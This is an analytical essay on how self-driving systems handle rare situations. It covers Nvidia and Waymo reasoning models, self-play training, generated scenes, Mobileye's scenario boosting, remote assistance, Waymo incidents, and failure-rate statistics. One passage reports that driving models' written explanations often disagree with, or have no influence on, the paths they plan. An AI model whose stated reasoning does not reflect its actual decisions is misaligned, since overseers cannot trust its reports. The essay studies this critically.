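Nvidia's last stage of training used reinforcement learning. Another AI model graded each explanation from 0 to 5, a simple program checked whether the explanation agreed with the path, and a further reward penalised unsafe paths.

| Rewards used | Grade for reasoning | Agreement with path | Path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
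| Reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Reasoning and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Reasoning, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding only good explanations improved the explanations, but they matched the driving less often. In one example from before this training, the model wrote that it would stop at a sign and then accelerate, but its path stopped halfway and did not resume. Close encounters fell most with the safety reward, while the reasoning grade fell slightly.

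Even high agreement would not show that the explanation causes the path. A model could write "slowing for the stop sign" and separately plan to slow down, with both based on the same image. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested for this by hiding the images, the motion record or the explanation, and by substituting different explanations. In Alpamayo-1.5, a later version of Nvidia's model, the path depended on the images and the car's recent motion, and the explanation had no measurable influence on it in any configuration.

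This is a serious problem for Olson's argument, because reasoning helps a car in an unfamiliar scene only if it changes what the car does. A new driver who works out that a road is flooded will stop, but a car will drive on if its model writes "the road is flooded" and then plans as it would for a dry road.

Training may be the cause. According to *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, a model rewarded for its path tends to skip its own reasoning, because going straight from images to a path is easier than going through an explanation. Nvidia's decoder can take this shortcut because it receives the images and motion as well as the explanation. The models in *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) still planned well without the explanation, or even without the images, but did worse without written information such as the car's speed and history. Cui and colleagues found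 much the same weakness in their planners.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) points out that comparing separately trained models cannot show whether any one model's path depends on its explanation. It instead rewrites the explanation inside a trained model, or deletes an important object from the image, and checks whether the path changes. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) distinguishes between failing to detect a hazard and detecting it without braking, which look alike from outside the model. In Waymo's San Antonio flood incident, the car detected the hazard but failed to act on it, although no public information connects the incident to a reasoning model.

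Alpamayo-R1 still planned better after learning to write explanations, perhaps because they directed the network's attention to the right parts of the scene during training. But that benefit comes from better labels on recorded scenes, and Olson's claim was about scenes with no recordings. The defect may also be fixable, since the tests covered particular models and rewarding agreement raised it considerably.

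### Delay and false explanations

Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds to produce a plan, during which a car at 65 miles an hour travels about 3 metres. If a larger model took two seconds, the car would travel 58 metres.

Nvidia's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* says that the company's newer model, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 32 billion parameters, three times as many as earlier versions. Developers run it in data centres to write explanations and plans for recorded scenes. They then use this output to train smaller models that fit in a car, a process called distillation. The survey warns that the smaller model may keep the better driving scores but give reasoning that doesn't faithfully reflect its decisions.

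Nvidia says the added size helps the model generalise from sparse examples. It cites the model's first place among nearly 40 on LingoQA, which tests how well models answer questions about driving scenes. Good answers are weak evidence of good driving as long as a model can plan a path that doesn't match what it says.

Waymo divides the work between two models. A fast one combines camera, lidar and radar readings for immediate decisions. A slower one, which Waymo trained with Google's Gemini, supplies "hints" about what a scene means. Waymo says models like the slower one respond too slowly to control the car directly and, without help, do not locate objects accurately enough. They can also hallucinate, or produce false statements. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that even the best models still do this, and that a car cannot "hit refresh" afterwards.

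A separate layer of Waymo's software checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, so it should catch a path that leads into a wall. It may help less when the slow model misreads an officer's gesture, because driving through the junction might stay within physical limits and look legal. In August 2026 Waymo gave an officer's hand signals as its example of when the slow model is crucial, and three months later it recalled its fleet because cars did not stay stopped for such signals. In the one collision Waymo described, the car had lost sight of the officer, so the fault may have been in retaining the order rather than interpreting it. Waymo has published no measurement of how much the slow model improves its driving.

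Today's reasoning models are mostly the old approach at larger scale, because more recordings could teach most of what they learn. They copy human driving paths and written explanations, and their general knowledge comes from more training material. A model whose explanation demonstrably changed its path in an unfamiliar scene would be new, and close to the AI capable of reasoning that Marcus asked for in 2023.

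### Practice without human examples

In self-play, one policy controls every vehicle in a simulation and improves by trial and error. The traffic around each vehicle improves as the policy does. Simulated crashes do no harm, so the policy can crash millions of times and learn what leads up to each crash. Recordings of human driving contain hardly any crashes. *TerraTransfer++* (Xiong, Li et al., 2026) puts the rate at about one collision in 16,000 hours of driving.

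Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, used self-play to adapt a driving policy from Boston to Singapore. They began with a policy that copied Boston drivers. They used a lane-level map of Singapore, its speed limits and its traffic density, but no recordings of anyone driving there. A program placed vehicles on the map and gave each a destination. The policy earned 1 point for reaching a destination and lost 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. A further penalty discouraged it from straying far from the Boston policy, so that it would keep driving like a person.

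Wang and colleagues tested the result on nine-second scenes. A run succeeded if the car reached its destination in time, and the realism score measured how closely the driving resembled human driving in Singapore.

| Policy | Data from Singapore | Success | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies Boston drivers | None | 42% | 0.68 |
| Copies Singapore drivers | 3,200 recorded scenes | 55% | 0.70 |
| Copies Boston drivers, then self-play | Map, speed limits, traffic density | 87–94% | 0.76–0.77 |
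| Recorded human driving | | 88% | 0.81 |

The human drivers do not score 100% because the researchers had to round their movements to the simulator's limited set of actions.

The theorems of Ben-David, Luu and colleagues rule out a guarantee of success in a new domain without correct answers from it. In self-play, the map and the scoring rule together supply those answers. They can mark ending up in the oncoming lane as a mistake without any recordings of Singapore drivers. This works to the extent that the simulator contains what matters about Singapore. About 70% of the improvement came from staying on the road, which a car can learn very well from a map, but Wang and colleagues say that a map does not capture local customs and conventions.

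The comparison with imitation is less impressive than it looks because the 3,200 recorded scenes total only eight hours of driving, and imitation improves with far more data. When Wang and colleagues added the Singapore recordings to self-play, the result improved only modestly, which is stronger evidence that most of the benefit came from the map. All the moving cars in the main test also ran the same policy, which probably made the test easier than driving among human drivers in Singapore. The policy received exact positions instead of camera images, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that it is ready for real roads.

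The researchers also trained a policy by self-play in Boston alone and tested it in Singapore. It did better than plain copying but far worse than the policy trained by self-play on Singapore's map. In this experiment, the same training method worked in every city the researchers tried, but one fixed policy did not.

### From simulated positions to real cameras

Xiong and colleagues, most of whom work at the simulation company Applied Intuition, trained a driving policy from scratch, without human examples of driving. It drove 2.4 billion simulated kilometres in 96 hours on 16 chips, and learned from rewards for general qualities such as reaching a goal, avoiding collisions, comfort and obeying traffic rules. Like the Singapore policy, it received positions and lane lines instead of images. A second network then learned to make the same choices from camera images. This training required 1.83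 million real frames (about 51 hours of footage), each paired with a description of the road and everyone on it.

The researchers tested the cameras-only version in HUGSim, a closed-loop simulator that rebuilds recorded streets in three dimensions. In one experiment, they gave every method the same frames, labels and computing budget, and changed only what the network learned from. Copying the human drivers in the footage scored 0.206, attaching a conventional perception module to the self-play policy scored 0.361, and their own method scored 0.574.

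This is the clearest evidence in the field that changing the method can achieve what more copying of the same footage could not. However, the self-play policy was trained on 2.4 billion kilometres of practice, while the network trained to copy driving footage had 51 hours of examples, which is tiny by industry standards.

Self-play also seems to help more in unusual situations. Given exact positions, the self-play policy scored 94.2 on a standard planning test, compared with 92.3 for the best earlier imitation planner. On InterPlan, a set of rare scenes in which other vehicles interact with the car, it scored 70.9, compared with 63.7. CaRL, the planner that held up best on German streets, also learned by trial and error.

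In HUGSim's "Extreme" scenes, however, the camera version scored 0.162, lower than the 0.227 scored by a policy that accelerates straight ahead and never reacts to anything. Xiong and colleagues reply that some of these scenes are implausible, because vehicles pass through one another and hit the car whatever it does. That is a fair complaint about the benchmark, but the method still has no good result on the "Extreme" scenes.

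The deeper limit is that a policy can practise only with what the simulator contains. This simulator describes each nearby road user only by position, speed, heading, size and type. A police officer holding up a hand and an officer waving traffic through would have identical entries, so the policy could not learn to tell them apart, however much it practised. Xiong and colleagues accept that imitation remains useful for hand signals and brake lights, and that their camera footage rarely includes severe weather. An engineer could add gestures, stop arms on school buses and deep water to the simulator, with rewards for responding properly, but each would need separate work, which is consistent with the many-solutions view.

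Self-play counts as a new method because it learns from consequences rather than examples. This supports one part of the separate-problem view, that copying people on easy roads is not enough. It supports the rest of the view less, because the camera version beat earlier systems on HUGSim's easy scenes as well as its hard ones. Waymo already trains its software with reinforcement learning in simulation. If "present methods" include that training, then cars on the road have been using the method that critics said was missing for some time.

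### Generating scenes that no car has recorded

Waymo (2026) built a world model, or learned driving simulator, on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar readings as well as camera images. An engineer can type a description, arrange the road and the other vehicles, change the car's actions in a recorded drive, or supply dashcam footage. The model then generates what the car's sensors would detect, and the driving software drives in the simulation. Nvidia (2026) has announced a similar model called OmniDreams.

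Waymo's examples of generated scenes include a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. Waymo says the model lets engineers explore situations "never directly observed by our fleet". That seems right, though other people have filmed elephants and floods. There may be no video of a tropical street under snow, another of the scenes, but the model can still combine palm trees from one source with snow from another. So it can generate an event that nobody has recorded, if somebody can describe it and similar parts appear in its training data.

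An event that nobody has recorded or described is much harder to generate. The model could produce one by chance if engineers let it vary scenes at random, and simulating as much driving as a whole fleet does might produce a one-in-a-million scene many times. But random variation on familiar videos will mostly give familiar scenes, and the videos give a model little basis for simulating the behaviour of something that did not exist when they were shot. For instance, videos from before electric scooters were common would not show how their riders weave through traffic.

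Covering the remaining cases also requires recognising that an unusual scene matters and that the car handled it badly. Waymo uses its AI critic for this. In December 2025 the company said its driver, simulator and critic all ran on the same underlying model and presented this as a strength, but it could also give them the same blind spots. If the underlying model had not learned that moving water can carry a car away, the simulator would generate a harmless flood, the driver would go through it and the critic would rate this as good driving. Building the newer simulator on Genie 3 may reduce this risk, since much of that simulator's knowledge comes from outside the shared model.

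Generating a realistic flood is not enough to teach a car how to respond to one. Waymo published its generated scene of a flooded cul-de-sac in February 2026. Two months later, one of its cars in San Antonio drove into water that it had detected, according to NHTSA. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that several others got stuck on flooded streets in November and blocked traffic. Waymo has not said whether it trained its software on generated floods, so these incidents are not a test of the world model. But whether a car should drive on depends on the water's depth, which often can't be judged from an image of the surface. If the generator gets the depth wrong, it would train the car to make the same mistake.

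Waymo does not think simulation is enough. It wrote in 2025 that "no amount of simulation" can reproduce the range of situations its cars meet when nobody is at the wheel. The following August it added that driverless operation reveals novel situations that simulations "might unconsciously smooth over". Waymo has more driverless miles than its American rivals, so it benefits from saying that those miles are irreplaceable. But criticising its own simulator does not help it sell anything, so the admission deserves some weight.

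A world model changes the source of the training scenes but not the learning method. It is closer to the old approach at a larger scale, with internet videos added to the fleet's. If generated scenes reduce failures on real roads, that will support the continuity view, though Waymo has released no figures showing such a reduction. Even then, the many-solutions view would still hold as long as engineers have to think of each kind of scene before they can request it. A generator that works from their requests covers only the edge cases they have listed, and Olson objected that nobody can finish that list.

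## Methods that treat remaining cases one class at a time

Mobileye agrees that the remaining cases vary widely, but thinks software can compile the list that Olson says nobody can finish. Developers can also rely less on listing cases in advance by putting fixed rules around the driving model, letting the car consult a person, or keeping it out of situations it handles badly. Most companies combine several of these methods, and each one fails if nobody notices the difficulty in time.

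### Scenario boosting

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road, facing oncoming traffic. The scene is so rare that a car could get it wrong every time and still have a good average record. They propose scenario boosting, which adapts boosting, an older technique that retrains a model with extra weight on the examples it got wrong. Ordinary boosting is poorly suited to driving because a single mislabelled example can get more and more weight, and the training data may contain too few versions of a rare scene.

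Scenario boosting puts the extra weight on kinds of scene instead of single examples. Meteor, an AI agent that works with images and text, runs the process:

1. Meteor looks at the driving model's failures and proposes a cause in words. In one example, it suggested that the model expected to see a head, torso and legs, and so overlooked people who were partly hidden.
2. It turns this hypothesis into searches, such as "feet hidden by car hood", and runs them on millions of hours of indexed footage. If there are too few real examples, a second tool can generate more. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) calls this tool Genario and says it can vary the obstacle, road layout, weather and light.
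3. Meteor tests the driving model on the new examples. If the model does much worse on them than on average, Meteor accepts that the class of failure is real.
4. The driving model trains on examples from that class, and the process starts again.

Let p(s) be the share of driving that scenario s makes up, and L(θ, s) the average loss of a model with parameters θ over many variations of that scenario. The two kinds of training then have these objectives:

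Ordinary training: minimise the sum of p(s) × L(θ, s) over all scenarios

Scenario boosting: minimise the largest L(θ, s) of any named scenario

The second objective leaves out p(s), so a failure counts fully however rare it is. Averaging within each scenario keeps one odd or mislabelled frame from dominating.

Suppose that one scene in 10,000 contains a fallen rider and all the others are ordinary merges. A developer has to choose between two models:

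| Model | Failures when merging | Failures with a fallen rider | Average | Worst scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0% | 90% | 1.009% | 90% |
| B | 1.1% | 10% | 1.101% | 10% |

Ordinary training selects A, while scenario boosting selects B. In a million scenes, B mishandles 80 fewer fallen riders than A but about 1,000 more merges. That trade is good if a bad merge causes a moment's hesitation, but poor if it often causes a crash. Because scenario boosting's objective ignores how often each type of failure happens, its loss has to reflect how serious each type is.

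The objective also works poorly when failures in a scenario are mostly unavoidable. Suppose that in a third scenario a child runs out too late for any car to stop, and every model fails 95% of the time. A and B then have the same worst failure rate, so the objective no longer favours B, and training would keep concentrating on a scenario it can't improve. A developer could avoid this by measuring each scenario against what a good driver would achieve, but Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua do not discuss the problem.

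### Is the tail "enumerable"?

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that the long tail is huge but "enumerable once you have the right semantic tools". This is partly true by definition, because they count an error as reproducible only if the agent can name the scenario. A network might fail because of a pattern in its sensor readings that people have no name for and can't recognise. Meteor could not search for such a failure or request variations of it, so the method would not cover it, however often it recurred.

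Mobileye also says that Meteor does not pursue "black swan" events, combinations of rare conditions that will essentially never happen again. Ignoring any single such event makes sense, but Koopman worried that in a heavy tail these events might matter a great deal in total. If they caused a tenth of a car's serious failures, even perfect scenario boosting would not prevent those failures.

Most of Mobileye's published examples are failures to detect something, such as debris or a half-hidden pedestrian. The method could in principle cover bad decisions too, but it would need scenes where the right decision is known. According to NHTSA, the Waymo car in San Antonio had detected the flood, so more training to detect water would not have been enough.

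There is no public evidence yet of how well Meteor works. Mobileye has not published how many classes Meteor has found, how many of its hypotheses pass the check, or how far errors fall after retraining. The idea is plausible, because making rare scenes common in training should help even if Mobileye's argument about slow learning rates is wrong.

Scenario boosting is hard to assign to one view. It uses the same procedure for a mattress as for a fallen rider, so if it works for every kind of failure, it is the single method for finding and fixing them that people who hold the many-solutions view believe cannot exist. Yet it produces a separate set of training examples for each class, much as they would expect. The breadth of the classes matters more than which view the method fits. Bulky clothing, a car bonnet and the edge of an image hide people in different scenes, but under Meteor's hypothesis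 these cases all have one cause. If most classes are that broad, there may be few enough to cover them all.

### Rules around a learned planner

A rule layer is a conventional program that checks a learned planner's proposed path against conditions that engineers have written. If the path breaks a condition, the program rejects it and the car does something simpler, such as braking. Engineers can test these conditions without understanding how the planner chose the path.

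Tesla applies limits of this kind to its remote staff. Tesla wrote to Senator Edward Markey, who questioned seven companies about remote assistance in February 2026, that a worker can take direct control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at no more than 10 mph. The software also checks the connection and the car's condition before it accepts a command. May Mobility's cars have a set of pre-approved behaviours, and a person may have to approve a manoeuvre outside that set.

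A rule such as "never drive too fast to stop within the distance you can see is clear" can cover cases that nobody has named. If a car can see 30 metres of clear road, takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the rule limits it to about 36 mph. The limit is the same whether what lies beyond is a mattress, a fallen rider or an elephant.

This rule requires the car to measure the clear distance correctly, but not to detect that it is in difficulty. If the perception software mistakes the mattress for a shadow, the rule allows full speed. More specific rules need more specific facts. A rule against passing a stopped school bus is useless if the software wrongly classifies the bus's lights as off.

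Rules also do little to help a planner that drives badly in a new place. In the tests on German streets, the imitation planner with rule checks did about as well as the imitation planners without them, though the planners also differed in other ways.

### What remote workers can do

Remote assistance gives the car access to a person's general knowledge, so it can help with cases that no engineer has foreseen. The companies' letters to Markey describe different powers:

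| Company | What a remote worker can do |
|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice, but never drive |
| May Mobility | Suggest a manoeuvre or approve one that the car proposes |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path |
| Waymo | Answer questions or suggest a path; specialists can also move a stopped car onto a freeway shoulder at 2 mph |
| Tesla | Change the path, nudge the car forwards or back, and in rare cases drive it slowly |

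Waymo said it had never used its 2 mph tool outside training. Its cars request help with tasks ranging from checking whether a passenger has left the car dirty to finding a way round an obstacle. A car may also request a check even when it could confidently proceed without one.

Outsiders cannot tell how often people help the cars. All seven companies refused to say, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo says in its letter that requests for help per mile have fallen, and that the car resolves the "vast majority" of them before anyone answers.

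Staffing figures give only a rough idea of how often agents answer requests from cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which drove over four million miles a week. Agents would be answering one request about every 6 miles if each answer took 30 seconds and they were busy half the time, but one about every 110 miles if each took two minutes and they were busy a tenth of the time.

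Marcus, in *Rethinking “driverless cars”*, an older post about Cruise, complained that nobody had published safety figures separating the software's contribution from the remote staff's, which is still a fair complaint. He also called remote assistance "basically just driver assist" with the assistant outside the car. That overstates the role of Waymo's agents. A person supervising from the driver's seat can brake to prevent a crash, whereas Waymo's agents do not watch the road and only answer questions.

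### When the answer is wrong

Every company told Markey that its software would ignore dangerous advice. In its letter, Waymo described a car that waited to follow a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Markey's office doubts that this protection is reliable, and cites the Waymo car in Austin that passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it a wrong answer.

The two examples differ in how well the car can check the advice. It can check a suggested path against its own sensors, which may show a cyclist in the way. When it sends a question because it can't interpret what its sensors show, it has much less to check the answer against. This check is therefore weakest for the questions that most need a person. The NTSB's account shows that the car in Austin had detected that it was uncertain and stopped, but the system still failed.

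Markey's office also criticises Waymo for using staff in the Philippines and for slow connections. Neither explains the Austin incident very well, because the worker was in Michigan and the car was standing still when it sent the question. Waymo's typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for American centres and 250 for foreign ones, which matters little when a car is stationary. The time a person takes to reply matters more, especially when many cars need help at once.

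### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm it was safe to go. According to Waymo's filing to California's Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026), some signals had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

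Between noon and 11 pm, the 829 Waymo cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Some stops were due to ordinary congestion, so the total overstates the trouble caused by dark traffic signals. The total also counts stops rather than cars, although SFCTA, the county transportation authority, wrote of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

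The consequences were still serious. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. An emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). A state law now requires companies to connect these callers to a person within 30 seconds.

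The total workload does not seem to have been the problem. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If every crossing had needed a 30-second answer, 70 agents could have handled them all in about 50 minutes. The requests may have come in a sharp burst (Waymo blames a "concentrated spike"), taken much longer than 30 seconds each, or needed agents with a particular certificate.

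Enough agents to handle independent requests may be too few when many requests share a cause. If 3,000 cars each need one 30-second answer an hour, at random times, about 25 agents are busy on average, so 70 are more than enough. If 800 cars need an answer in the same minute, the last one waits nearly six minutes for those 70 agents. Waiting cars then block other cars, which may need help too. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that agents may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

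Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The cars detected their own uncertainty and requested help as designed, but no single car could detect that hundreds of others were doing the same.

Waymo's fix supplies that missing information. A surge in questions about dead signals now alerts its staff, who can mark a whole region as blacked out. Cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a Waymo manager said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This is a sensible remedy for power cuts, but it removes a human check from each junction, so it relies on the cars handling dark signals as well as Waymo says they do.

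### Staying away and stopping

A company can also withdraw its cars from a domain. Aguilar Prieto reported that Waymo did this on freeways nationwide in November 2026. Withdrawal has an advantage over the other methods when the boundary is a place, a time or a weather forecast, because the car does not have to recognise anything difficult. But somebody has to foresee the danger, and NHTSA's recall notice shows that Waymo imposed its limits on flood-prone roads only after the San Antonio incident.

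This method would have suited school buses, which run at known hours, but Waymo declined the Austin school district's request to keep its cars off the roads during those hours. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what should decide such cases when a company's cars are demonstrably breaking traffic law. He notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars. A company that makes this decision alone has to weigh a risk to other people against its own lost fares.

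The last resort for a car in trouble is to stop somewhere safe. This is the most general remedy in this section, because the car only has to detect that something is wrong, not identify what. Aurora says a truck will pull off the freeway if no remote worker responds. Waymo says a car that loses its connection will look for a place to pull over. In the power cut, however, cars waiting for slow replies stayed at the junctions.

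Stopping can also endanger people outside the car, even if it keeps the passengers safe, for example when a car halts in front of a fire engine. The Waymo car that hit a child in Santa Monica stopped in its lane, and the NTSB says that a remote worker called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Markey's office objects that the plan to pull over works only if a car can get off the road without the help it failed to get. That objection is strongest on freeways, where the shoulder may be closed and a stopped car is in the path of fast traffic.

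### Knowing when to ask or stop

Remote assistance and safe stops both depend on the car detecting that it cannot handle a situation. If it does not detect this, it keeps driving as normal. Waymo's cars may have done this in freeway construction zones, according to NHTSA's record of the recall.

A monitor for this purpose has to choose between missed dangers and false alarms. Suppose that cars drive four million miles a week and meet a situation they can't handle once in 10,000 miles, or 400 times:

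| Monitor | Dangers caught | Dangers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive: catches 99%, one false alarm per 100 miles | 396 | 4 | 40,000 |
| Less sensitive: catches 90%, one false alarm per 1,000 miles | 360 | 40 | 4,000 |

With the sensitive monitor, 99% of alarms are false. These cause many needless stops or a heavy load on remote staff, who may also start to assume that new alarms are harmless. The less sensitive monitor misses ten times as many dangers.

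A monitor could measure how much a scene differs from the training data, using a classifier that tells two domains apart, like the one Ben-David and colleagues used to estimate divergence. Such a monitor could flag easy scenes and miss dangerous ones. A pedestrian with a disco ball would set it off, though the car only has to avoid the pedestrian. A stopped school bus can be dangerous, but it probably would not set off the monitor because it is a familiar sight.

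A car may also leave its domain when nothing strange is in view. Validas (2026), a German firm that sells advice on software safety, argues that companies describe their domains in abstract terms so they can reuse the descriptions in many cities. The descriptions leave out unusual local events, and the harder task is to detect in real time that conditions no longer match the description.

An example occurred in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, when more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for a fireworks show and blocked it for hours (KQED, 2026). To each car, the scene may have looked like an ordinary traffic jam. Only someone watching the whole fleet could know that an unusual number of its cars were in the same place. Waymo had introduced its fleet-wide alert months earlier, but the alert it described responds to questions about dead traffic signals.

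## What evidence would tell the views apart

The fireworks jam in San Francisco could be one of the few problems left or one of an endless series, and a single incident can't show which. Choosing between the three views requires measurements whose results would differ depending on which view is right.

### What each view predicts

| Measurement | Continuity view | Separate-problem view | Many-solutions view |
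|---|---|---|---|
| Data and engineering needed for each new domain | Fall for domains of equal difficulty; harder ones cost more, but present methods are enough | Jump at each hard domain, where more data of the same kind barely help | Fall for ordinary driving but not for the leftover cases |
| Failure rate in the first months | Keeps falling as local data arrive | Levels off at a high rate until the method changes | Falls, then levels off at a mixture of unrelated failures |
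| Effect of training in one domain on others | Improves them, including harder ones | Improves similar domains but not hard ones | Improves ordinary driving but not the leftover cases |
| Fixed failures that return in altered form | Become rarer, because fixes carry over to variants | Stay common in hard domains | Stay common everywhere, because each fix is narrow |
| New kinds of failure per million miles | Rise in a new domain, then fall steadily | Stay high in hard domains, however low in easy ones | Level off well above zero, even in familiar domains |
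| Decides nothing: some failures soon after a launch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decides nothing: more failures in total as the fleet grows | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decides nothing: low crash rates in easy domains | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decides nothing: less work for each new city that resembles earlier ones | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The continuity and separate-problem views differ most on what happens in a hard domain as the cars collect more data there. The best test of the many-solutions view is how often new kinds of failure appear in a place where the cars have driven for years.

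Much of the evidence used in public arguments belongs in the last four rows. For example, Waymo's statement that local differences are "becoming fewer with every city" is weak evidence if the cities are alike. A single failure that recurs after a recall is also weak evidence, since any imperfect fix can let a failure recur.

### Estimating how many kinds of failure remain

A developer can estimate how much of the tail is still unknown from the failures it has already logged. The method comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who developed it while trying to break the German Enigma cipher, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts. Their estimate is

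chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total failures

If a log contains 500 failures and 60 of them are each the only example of their kind, the chance that the next failure is of a new kind is about 60/500, or 12%. If one failure is removed from the log at random, the chance that the other 499 include nothing like it is exactly 60/500. The next failure on the road is in much the same situation, because it too is compared with a log that doesn't include it.

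The estimate also shows how much a company could gain by fixing every kind of failure it knows about. Suppose the 500 failures happened over 10 million miles, or 50 per million miles. About 12% of that rate, or 6 per million, comes from kinds nobody has logged, so fixing every known kind would cut the rate from 50 to about 6. The two cars in the discussion of Koopman's heavy tail failed equally often, but the estimate is close to 0% for the car with 10 kinds of failure and 99% for the car with 100,000.

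The chance that the next failure is of a new kind can mislead if a company reports it without the failure rate. Suppose engineers fix every known kind of failure, and the car then fails 60 times in the next 10 million miles. If 57 of those failures are the only examples of their kind, the chance that the next one is new has risen from 12% to 95%, although the car fails only about an eighth as often. New kinds would still appear at 5.7 per million miles, slightly fewer than the 6 expected before, as the many-solutions view predicts. If 15 were the only examples of their kind instead, new kinds would appear at 1.5 per million miles, and the company would be running out of new kinds to find.

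Koopman proposed tracking something similar, the "surprise arrival rate", in *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020). Software engineers have used related methods for decades to judge whether a program is reliable enough to release. If surprises have been infrequent, they will probably stay infrequent in the near future, as long as the company is "really looking", since a company that stops investigating odd behaviour will also record fewer surprises.

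The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a kind of failure. If engineers sort the 500 failures into broad groups such as "roadworks", perhaps only one group has a single member, and the estimate is 0.2%. If they sort by the exact road layout, weather and time of day, 400 failures might be unique, and the estimate is 80%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows this problem in recordings from wearable motion sensors. Splitting the 14 recorded activities by sensor tilt and intensity of movement produced 78 categories and raised the share of the data in categories with too few examples. With even finer categories, about 95% of the data fell into categories with fewer than five examples each.

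The developer therefore has to define the categories before looking at the failures, and outsiders should be able to check them. One reasonable rule would count two failures as the same kind if a fix for one also removes the other in simulation. That takes more work than sorting failures by scene, but it tests whether they need separate fixes, as the many-solutions view claims.

The method also assumes that failures are independent and that the software stays the same. If seven cars drive into one closed lane on the same day, the log contains seven examples of a kind of failure that may have come up only once independently. Counting each car separately would make the tail look better explored than it is. The estimate also never proves that the list is complete, because a new type of scenario can always turn up, as *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer,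 Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) points out.

### How many clean miles are enough

A company may have seen none of the most serious failures. If such failures happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). That chance is 5% when rn is about 3. After n miles without a failure, we can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

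To rule out a rate above one event per 10 million miles, a company needs to drive 30 million miles without an event. If one event happens, it needs about 47 million miles, and if two happen, about 63 million. Those miles have to come from the domain in question, because 30 million miles in Phoenix can't rule out a higher rate in snow.

Waymo drives over four million miles a week, so it covers 30 million miles in less than eight weeks. If 1% of its driving were in snow, 30 million snowy miles would take more than 14 years, and after each major software change it would be unclear whether the earlier miles still counted. California now requires 50,000 miles with a test driver before it lets an ordinary-sized car drive without one, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Even if a car drove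 all of those miles without an event, the true rate could be as high as one event per 17,000 miles.

The rule also helps in reading published results. By March 2026, Waymo listed a 100% reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths in three areas:

| Area | Driverless miles | Serious crashes | Upper limit by the rule of three, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
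| Los Angeles | 51.8 million | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 15.8 million | 0 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 5.4 million | 0 | 0.56 | 0.23 |

In Los Angeles, the upper limit is well below the human rate, which is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer of these crashes. In Atlanta, the limit is more than twice the human rate, and human drivers would have had about a 29% chance of covering the same distance without a serious crash. The three headline percentages are identical, but the confidence intervals Waymo publishes with them show the difference.

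### What a pooled average can hide

Suppose a fleet drives 99 million miles on city streets with 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, and one million miles in snow with 6 per million. If human drivers have 3.8 per million in both domains, the company can truthfully report an overall rate of 0.65, which is 83% below the human rate, even though its rate in snow is 58% above it. The snow figure barely changes the average because so little of the driving happened there, which is always the case when a company has just entered a domain.

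Waymo's results already vary by type of crash. Up to March 2026, its overall reduction in injury crashes was 82%. The reduction was 96% for collisions between vehicles at junctions (13 crashes against an expected 340) and 48% for rear-end crashes (73 against an expected 139), including those in which another driver hit a Waymo from behind.

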